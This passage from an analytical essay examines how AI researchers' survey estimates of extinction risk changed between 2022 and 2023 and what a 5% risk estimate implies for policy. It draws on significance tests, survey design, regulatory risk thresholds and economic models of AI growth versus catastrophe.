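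AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. When AlexChalk asked an online forum for newer surveys in July 2025 (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts also promised them soon in an FAQ from around the time the 2023 paper appeared in a journal. In November 2026, Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. There is no sign of a fifth round, so the latest published answers are those from 2023, now more than three years old.

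Surveys that ask different questions can't be compared to measure a change in opinion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. These figures don't show that support for a slowdown rose, because a person can favour a slowdown without feeling optimistic about it.

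Kestin and Soares faced the same difficulty when they compared their Harvard audience with the researchers surveyed in 2023. They list the years between the two surveys as one of five possible reasons for the audience's higher answers, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, even though the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. In 2022, the median would have risen to 10% or more if about 2% of respondents had moved their answers up to that range. In 2023, that would have taken about 12% of respondents, while a move by about 8% to answers below 5% would have lowered the median.

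After 2022, the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more fell by ten percentage points, and the median did not change. If the share had instead risen by three points, the median would have doubled, and newspapers could have reported that researchers now saw twice the danger.

The mean fell by about five points between 2022 and 2023. If ten in every hundred respondents had merely gone from 10% to 5%, it would have fallen by only half a point, so most of the drop must have come from much higher answers. Answers below 10% contributed only a point or so to the mean in each round. Fewer respondents answered 10% or more in 2023, and the average of those answers must have fallen from roughly 27% in 2022 to roughly 20%.

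### Checking the fall against chance

Two samples from an unchanged population will nearly always give slightly different shares. The standard error measures how large such accidental differences typically are. For two independent samples, with shares p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

In 2022, 48% of 559 people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and in 2023, 38% of 2,704 did. The standard error of the difference is

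√(0.48 × 0.52/559 + 0.38 × 0.62/2,704) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The ten-point fall is more than four times as large. If nothing had changed except the luck of the draw, a gap of this size would turn up less than once in 50,000 pairs of surveys. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 5.5 to 14.5 points, so its exact size is much less certain than its existence.

Some people took part in both rounds, so the samples aren't fully independent. This probably makes the test too conservative, because people who answer twice tend to give similar answers, which reduces how much the results differ by chance.

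Grace and colleagues ran a significance test on the HLMI dates but don't report one for the risk answers. Among respondents asked to name the year for a given probability, and with the most extreme answers excluded, the 50% date moved 12.5 years earlier (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). The headline dates shifted by a similar amount, but they also depend on how analysts combine individual forecasts, the subject of *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). The test is useful because it compares the answers themselves.

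The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment are far less informative about change. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, which gives a share near 50% a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The true share behind a reported 47% could easily be 40% or 54%. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the same question, and the margin shrank to less than 3 points. But the smaller 2022 sample limits how precisely the two years can be compared. If the share of respondents answering 10% or more had fallen by ten points on this question too, the usual test would have detected the drop only about two-thirds of the time.

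AI Impacts says in its FAQ that respondents have given fairly consistent answers about very bad outcomes since 2016. That is true of the medians, which were 5% for the general direct question and 10% for the question about control in both 2022 and 2023. But a median can stay the same even when the share of respondents answering above it falls by ten percentage points, so matching medians are weak evidence that opinion didn't change.

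### Different people in each round

A significance test can rule out chance, but it can't show whether experts changed their minds or different experts answered. The two rounds differed in at least two ways that could matter.

One is where the respondents had published. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they wrote to all the authors they could reach from six venues. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original two. Suppose those people hadn't changed at all, and 48% of them still answered 10% or more. The share among everyone else, x, would then have to satisfy

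0.58 × 48% + 0.42 × x = 38%,

which gives an x of about 24%. For the new venues to explain the whole fall, their authors would have to be half as likely as NeurIPS and ICML authors to give a high answer.

Grace and colleagues say that the NeurIPS and ICML authors had "very similar opinions" to the full sample, which would rule this out. But the table they cite compares only forecast dates. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differ by a quarter of a year, and most of the other gaps are under half a year, though the gap for full automation of labor is about six years. The table omits the most relevant comparison, which is between the groups' answers about extremely bad outcomes. People who agree on when a technology will arrive can still disagree about whether it will be a disaster. AI Impacts could easily add this comparison, since it has already sorted the respondents by venue.

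The FAQ makes a different argument, that answers on existential risk stayed similar after the organisers expanded the survey to six venues. This compares one round with another, so it can't separate the effect of the added venues from a change of opinion. The original group could have become more worried while the new group was less worried, leaving the overall answers similar.

The surveys also had different completion rates, with 73% of respondents finishing in 2022 and 95% in 2023. The long-run question came late enough to be affected. In 2022, 559 of the 738 participants (76%) answered it, compared with 97% in 2023. If the people who left early in 2022 were less worried than those who stayed, the 48% was too high.

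About 268 people answered 10% or more in 2022. If 97% of that year's respondents had reached the question, there would have been roughly 160 more answers. If all of those had been below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would have been 37%, slightly below the 2023 figure. That assumption is extreme, but if the missing people had been half as likely as the rest to answer 10% or more, the share would have been 43%, and about half of the fall from 2022 to 2023 would disappear.

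Together, the two effects could explain the difference even if each were modest. If the corrected share is 43%, the share among authors from outside NeurIPS and ICML would have to be 31% to account for the rest. Nobody has shown that either group was this much less worried, but neither assumption is absurd.

New entrants are a less likely explanation. AI is a young and growing field, so each survey round reaches many people who weren't in the field for the last one. But in 2023, people with at least five years in their current area were slightly less likely than the whole sample to give extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance (54% against 58%). About half of respondents had that much experience, which implies a share of around 61% among the rest. If that pattern is typical, an influx of newcomers should have raised the figures rather than lowered them. This is weak evidence, because the data on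 experience probably come from a fairly small group.

The answers therefore did fall between the two rounds, and some of that fall may well reflect people changing their minds, though how much is unknown. It is safer to say that the 2023 round gives no sign of growing worry about extremely bad outcomes. If worry had grown, changes in the sample would have had to offset that rise and also produce a ten-point fall.

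### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts' series is a repeated cross-section, which asks a new sample the same questions each time, whereas a panel returns to the same people. A repeated cross-section can show the net change in opinion, but it can miss many individual changes in opposite directions that a panel would record.

Suppose 100 researchers answer twice, and the number who give 10% or more falls from 48 to 38. Ten may have dropped below 10% while nobody moved the other way, or 30 may have dropped below it while 20 rose to 10% or more. Surveys that draw a separate sample each time couldn't distinguish these cases. A panel survey, which asks the same people both times, would show whether ten researchers or 50 had crossed the threshold.

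A panel can also measure the net change more precisely. If a share d of its members drops below the threshold, a share u rises above it and n people answer twice, the standard error of the net change is

√((d + u − (d − u)²)/n).

If 15% of a 559-person panel move down and 5% move up, the standard error of the change is 1.8 points. For two separate samples of 559, it would be 2.9 points, and each sample would need about two and a half times as many people to match the panel's precision.

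The advantage disappears if people's answers are unstable. If 30% go down and 20% go up, the panel's standard error rises to about 3 points, no better than with separate samples. That is close to the turnover we would see if people forgot their first answer and drew a new one at random from the group's distribution. This is a serious possibility for a question that many respondents had hardly considered, since even Carlsmith's carefully reasoned estimate moved partly with his mood.

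Organisers could measure this instability directly by asking some respondents again after two or three weeks, when little about AI has changed. If a fifth of them crossed the 10% line in that time, instability alone could explain why a similar share crossed it over a year.

The most obvious problem with panels is dropout. About half of the experts left the 2022 forecasting tournament before the end. In a hypothetical panel of 1,000 people, 480 answer 10% or more in the first round. If 60% of them return for the second round but only 45% of the others do, the share answering 10% or more appears to rise from 48% to 55% (288 of 522), even if nobody has changed their mind.

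Comparing each returning member's answer with her earlier one removes that error, because the 288 were already worried the first time. But this comparison can't show what happened to the people who left. Someone who has decided that AI risk is nonsense may stop answering surveys about it, and the panel would then miss a change of opinion it was meant to record.

Answering one survey can also affect a person's answer to the next. A researcher who had never thought about extinction might read about it after the first survey, making her second answer better informed than a typical colleague's. Another might remember writing 5% and write it again to be consistent. The first reaction makes opinion look more changeable than it is in the field, and the second makes it look more stable. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have many chances to react in either way, since they answer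 surveys every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

A panel also becomes less representative over time. One recruited in 2023 would include people who have since left research and miss everyone who entered later. This makes a fresh sample better for finding out what AI researchers think now, although a panel is still the better way to tell whether individuals have changed their minds.

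AI Impacts' series already contains, by accident, some information about how individual researchers' answers change. Grace and colleagues note that many researchers have taken earlier rounds, so their latest answers aren't first reactions. But their published comparisons treat each round as a whole and don't follow these people from one round to the next.

### A design for the next round

The best design would combine a fresh sample with a panel of returning respondents. AI Impacts could keep inviting recent authors from the same six venues and also invite past respondents, whether or not they had published that year. It would report the fresh sample's answers as current opinion and use the panel's answers to study change.

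The organisers should keep the exact wording, order and blank answer box of the long-run question and the general question about extinction or disempowerment. They should test other formats, such as odds or lists of rare events, on separate, randomly chosen groups of respondents, so that the main results stay comparable with earlier surveys. They should also publish the risk answers of NeurIPS and ICML authors separately from those of other respondents, which would give comparable results from the same venues back to 2022.

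Sample size matters more for comparisons than for a single round. Each round needs about 1,500 answers to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in a share near 40%. In 2023, the long-run question had more than enough answers, but the general direct question fell slightly short with 1,321. The other two direct questions had about 660 answers each, enough to reliably detect only changes of seven or eight points. Giving the general version, the most important of the three, to 60% of respondents instead of half would provide enough answers.

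The published results should include more than the median. The organisers could also report the shares who answered at least 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%, always using "at least", and the number who gave each exact answer. Readers could then see whether people had moved from 10% to 5% or from 60% to 20%. AI Impacts should name one of these shares in advance as the main comparison. The share answering at least 10% is the natural choice because earlier rounds reported it. Otherwise, anyone who wants to announce a change can pick whichever of the five shares moved most.

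AI Impacts tells respondents that it will anonymise the results, so before running a panel it would need a way to link each person's answers across rounds. It could ask at the end of the survey for permission to store a code for this purpose. If a fifth of the panel crossed the 10% line in either direction between rounds, about 620 people answering twice would be enough to detect a net change of five percentage points in the share above that line. With as many respondents as in 2023, the panel would be large enough if half of them agreed and half of those answered again.

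Researchers could also test whether taking the survey repeatedly changes people's answers. They would randomly select a third of the people who agreed to take part to skip the second round and return for the third. If this group's third-round answers differed from those of people who had taken all three surveys, the extra survey would be the likely cause, provided that similar proportions of both groups returned.

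Finally, if someone's answer had crossed 10% in either direction, researchers could ask one open question about what changed their mind. Someone who went from 5% to 20% might name a new model, a colleague's resignation or a conversation with a chatbot, or might say that they couldn't remember their first answer and had guessed both times.

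## What a 5% estimate supports as a basis for decisions

Better surveys would show more reliably how many AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more, but they couldn't settle what to do about the risk. People use the 5% figure in three ways that are easy to confuse.

AI Impacts uses 5% as a reporting cut-off when it describes the median view as at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. It uses 5% because the median happened to fall there, and would have written "at least 3%" if the median had been 3%.

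Other people use 5% to mark a risk too large to neglect. The figure may feel right because of the scientific convention of calling a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, but that convention is meant to limit false alarms in research and has nothing to do with the size of a danger. Whether a risk is negligible also depends on what is at stake. Most people who would ignore a 1% chance of rain would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

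Some readers also treat 5% as the level at which somebody has to act. No single level can do that job, because a precaution is worth taking if

cost < fall in probability × loss if the event happens.

The benefit of a precaution depends on how much it lowers the probability of extinction, and the total risk only limits how large that reduction can be. There is no reason to spend money on reducing a 5% risk if nobody can reduce it, while a cheap test that would eliminate a 0.1% risk may well be justified. A researcher's 5% estimate doesn't show how much any particular precaution would lower the risk.

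### The 5% in years and lives

A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000. Over a decade, it is about 0.5% a year, or 1 in 200. If the outcome is literal extinction, these are also each person's yearly chances of dying from it.

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected 410 million deaths (0.05 × 8.2 billion). This calculation assumes that either everyone dies or nobody does, so the figure is an average over those two outcomes, not a forecast. It is useful for comparing precautions, as Gowers did when he worked out how many lives a small cut in the risk would save.

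The figure of 410 million expected deaths needs two corrections before anyone applies it to the survey. AI Impacts' question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so if only a fifth of a respondent's 5% is for extinction, the expected toll is 82 million. The figure also assumes that extinction would happen while today's 8.2 billion people are alive. If it came in the 2110s, most of them would already have died of other causes, and most of the victims would be people who haven't been born yet.

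### Official limits for other hazards

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement that set safety goals for nuclear power plants. One goal is that people who live near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Another goal sets the same 0.1% limit for deaths from cancer. The NRC says the policy statement was not a regulation but influenced later regulatory decisions.

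The 0.1% is a share of another risk, so it can't be compared directly with the survey's 5%. Accidents of all kinds kill roughly 0.06% of Americans a year, so the goal for reactor accidents is about 0.00006% a year, or 1 in 1.7 million. A 5% risk spread over a century is about 0.05% a year, which is about 800 times the reactor goal and nearly as large as an average American's risk of dying in any accident. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.005% a year, is about 80 times the reactor goal.

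British regulators sort risks into three bands instead of applying a single limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out this approach for nuclear risks in 1988 and later extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the bands in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". An operator in the middle band therefore has to show that further precautions would be unreasonable, and can't rely on a number alone.

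The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Engineers can estimate a reactor's accident risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, and other engineers can check their work, whereas the survey collected opinions. The nuclear goal also covers one plant and the people living near it, while the 5% covers AI development everywhere and everyone alive.

Extinction would kill everyone at once. If each person faced a separate 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, about four million people would die annually and humanity would continue. A 1 in 2,000 annual chance of extinction gives each person the same risk, but in any given year either nobody would die from it, which is far more likely, or everyone would. People who think the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths should want a stricter limit on extinction risk.

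The benefits also differ, since other plants could supply a nuclear plant's electricity, while advanced AI might cure diseases that nothing else can. So the nuclear goals are good evidence that regulators wouldn't dismiss a 5% risk, or even a 0.38% risk, as negligible if they believed the figure, but they aren't enough to determine whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

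The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the benefits against the risk by imagining a planner who chooses for everyone. In his simplest model, each further year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and has a probability *δ* of ending the world. The planner should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, the planner should refuse any yearly risk above 10%/6, or about 1.7%. A risk of 5% a decade passes this test at first. But *v* rises as people get richer, so she should eventually stop.

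In a fuller version of the model, the whole risk comes at the moment when society adopts AI. The planner compares total wellbeing, *U*, with and without AI, and accepts any risk below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and each doubling covers half the remaining distance. In the second case, with *v* at 6 and today's consumption counted as 1, a person's wellbeing at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/c. That gives 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 7 if it becomes infinite.

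Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. He also assumes that 1% of people die each year and that the planner discounts the future by a further 1% a year, so that later years count for less. For γ = 2, this gives

U(without AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

U(with AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

The planner should therefore turn down a 5% risk, which is just above the cutoff. The cutoff is close to the survey's median only by coincidence, and small changes in the assumptions change it a lot. It is 1.9% with γ at 3 and 35% with γ just above 1. Faster growth makes much less difference. With γ at 2, even an AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would raise the cutoff only to 7.1%, because people are already close to the ceiling on utility.

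Longer lives would change the result much more than greater wealth would. If AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Lower mortality also complicates the common view that people who care about the distant future should be the most cautious. In the case with infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI halves mortality as well, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, since every later generation would live longer.

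Poorer people have more to gain from growth. For someone who consumes half the American average, Jones's formula with γ = 2 gives a cutoff of 10%. A 5% risk would then be worth taking for that person but slightly too high for the average American, though the same decision would apply to both.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and discount the future by 3% a year. With γ (which they call θ) at 1.5, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The cutoff rises to about 45% if γ is 1. One passage of the paper gives the first cutoff as 0.0028%, but its table and discussion both give 0.28%.

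The 0.28% also depends on an assumption about subsistence. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and give life at that level the same value as death. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone could survive on a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing only that value to 6 raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%, so the planner would accept a 5% risk instead of refusing it.

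Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. Even with γ at 1, she would give up 87.5% every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For a 5% chance, the same formula gives about 65%. An economy that grows by 30% a year would make up for an 87.5% cut in about seven years, so these sacrifices are less absurd than they sound.

The survey's median is not directly comparable to either cutoff, because both cutoffs concern extinction and apply only once society has adopted the technology. The long-run survey question fits the models better than the direct questions do, since it assumes that HLMI will exist.

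### Acting on a number nobody can check

All these calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no usable one exists. An estimate can draw on similar past cases or on a tested theory. Scientists have both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur. Forecasters have neither for extinction from AI, so they rely on their own judgement.

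A forecaster's good track record would add little support to a 5% estimate, because scoring rules barely penalise errors about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster whose only error is never giving a probability below 1%.

They also argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that "researchers guessed 5%" is a poor one to give a company that has to withhold a product. For this reason, their objection applies only to public policy. They don't object to academics studying such forecasts, and think private companies may find them helpful.

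An example illustrates AI Impacts' reply that every policy rests on some guess about the future. Suppose a safety programme would cost the United States $1 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so at that rate the lives of the country's 340 million people are worth $3,400 trillion. The programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1/3,400, or about 0.03 percentage points. Since that is a tenth of the total risk, the total must be about 0.3%. A government that rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.3%, or as if the programme would achieve less than promised.

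With this calculation, officials only have to decide whether the risk is above 0.3%, which is easier than deciding whether it is 2% or 8%. The calculation doesn't make the survey's estimate any more reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself an estimate. A reader objected in the comments that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader sensibly suggested that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

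Another comment raises a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve, which is that a forecast may be low because it assumes people will act to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, a forecast that included efforts to deflect it would be lower, but it would be a mistake to cancel those efforts because the forecast was low. AI Impacts' respondents may likewise have assumed that governments and companies would step in. If so, a government that relaxed because of their 5% would be removing the precautions that made it so low.

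Regulators have some experience with dangers they can't measure. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the British bands apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". An AI company could therefore have to show that it had taken every reasonable precaution, even if nobody agreed on a probability.

### Why 5% is not a case of Pascal's mugging

Some people treat extinction as so great a loss that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

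Philosophers also discuss a version with finite stakes, called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a passer-by for her wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. When she replies that this is too unlikely, he promises more lives. He can raise the number faster than she lowers the probability, so if she decides by multiplying the two, she will eventually hand over the wallet.

Pascal's mugging relies on a tiny probability and a stake that the mugger can inflate at will, but the argument for acting on a 5% estimate of extinction risk relies on neither. People routinely pay to avoid a 1 in 20 chance of losing something they value, and the expected loss from extinction is large even if only the people alive today are counted.

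A one in a trillion chance of losing 100 billion billion future lives is an expected loss of 100 million lives. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the expected loss falls to less than a hundredth of a life. A 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 410 million lives even when only people alive today are counted.

One research grant might reduce a 5% risk by only a millionth of its size, but its expected benefit would be about 410 lives, without counting future generations. The grant would make a small contribution to reducing a substantial risk, much as one taxpayer contributes to a flood barrier, which makes it less like a Pascal's mugging than its tiny effect suggests. Even if every researcher who wrote 5% had meant one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,200 lives, which is large enough for an ordinary safety regulator to care about.

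Promises about the benefits of AI can also work like Pascal's mugging. In Jones's model with γ at 1 or below, wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing", and most of his analysis uses higher values of γ.

### Decisions at 0.4%, 5% and 25%

The superforecasters' 0.4%, the AI researchers' 5% and the summit attendees' 25% refer to different outcomes and dates. If we treat all three as a one-off risk of extinction from AI, we can see which decisions depend on which estimate is used. The planner in the economic models would decide as follows.

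| Model and assumptions | Cutoff | 0.4% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ just above 1 | 35% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 4.9% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 1.9% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Jones, γ = 2, AI halves the death rate | 29% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same, with a year of life worth 6 years of consumption | 16% | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

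In half the rows, the planner makes the same choice whichever estimate she believes. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can still disagree about building advanced AI, because one expects the technology to lengthen lives or cares more about growth than the other does.

Society may not get to make that choice, since AI companies are building the technology anyway. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes the technology will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

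In his main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction that comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A planner who ignores future generations and values a life at $10 million should then spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade. The results below apply the same equation to the three estimates, first assuming that the whole risk falls within ten years and then that only a tenth of it does.

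| Estimate | Yearly spending if all of the risk falls within ten years | Yearly spending if a tenth of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6% of GDP | Nothing |
| 5% | 33% of GDP | 8% of GDP |
| 25% | 48% of GDP | 26% of GDP |

When the risk falls matters about as much as its size. A 5% risk spread over a century justifies only slightly more spending than a 0.4% risk in the next ten years. The warnings by Anthropic staff in September 2026 concerned the next decade or less, so the left-hand column of results applies to them. For risks below about 0.24% within ten years, the planner should spend nothing, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to justify spending it.

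The figure of 33% of GDP should not be taken literally, because Jones chose the effectiveness of safety spending as an illustration and no existing research programme could absorb that much money. When he ran ten million simulations with different assumptions and risks of up to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Still, even a hundredth of 8% of American GDP is over $20 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, though the field has grown since.

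Jones also mentions that it may be best to delay AI until it is safer, but doesn't calculate when a delay would be worthwhile. By adding a one-year delay to his model with γ at 2, we can calculate how far the risk would have to fall during that year to make up for the lost growth.

| Risk if society adopts AI now | Risk needed after a year's delay | The same, if AI would halve the death rate |
|---|---|---|
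| 0.4% | 0.21% or less | No reduction is enough |
| 5% | 4.9% or less | 4.4% or less |
| 25% | 25% (no reduction needed) | 24.8% or less |

If the extinction risk is 0.4%, a year of safety work would have to remove nearly half of it to be worth the wait. If AI would also halve the death rate, even removing all of the risk wouldn't be enough. At a 5% risk, the year of work would have to remove about a fiftieth of the risk, or about a ninth if AI would also halve the death rate.
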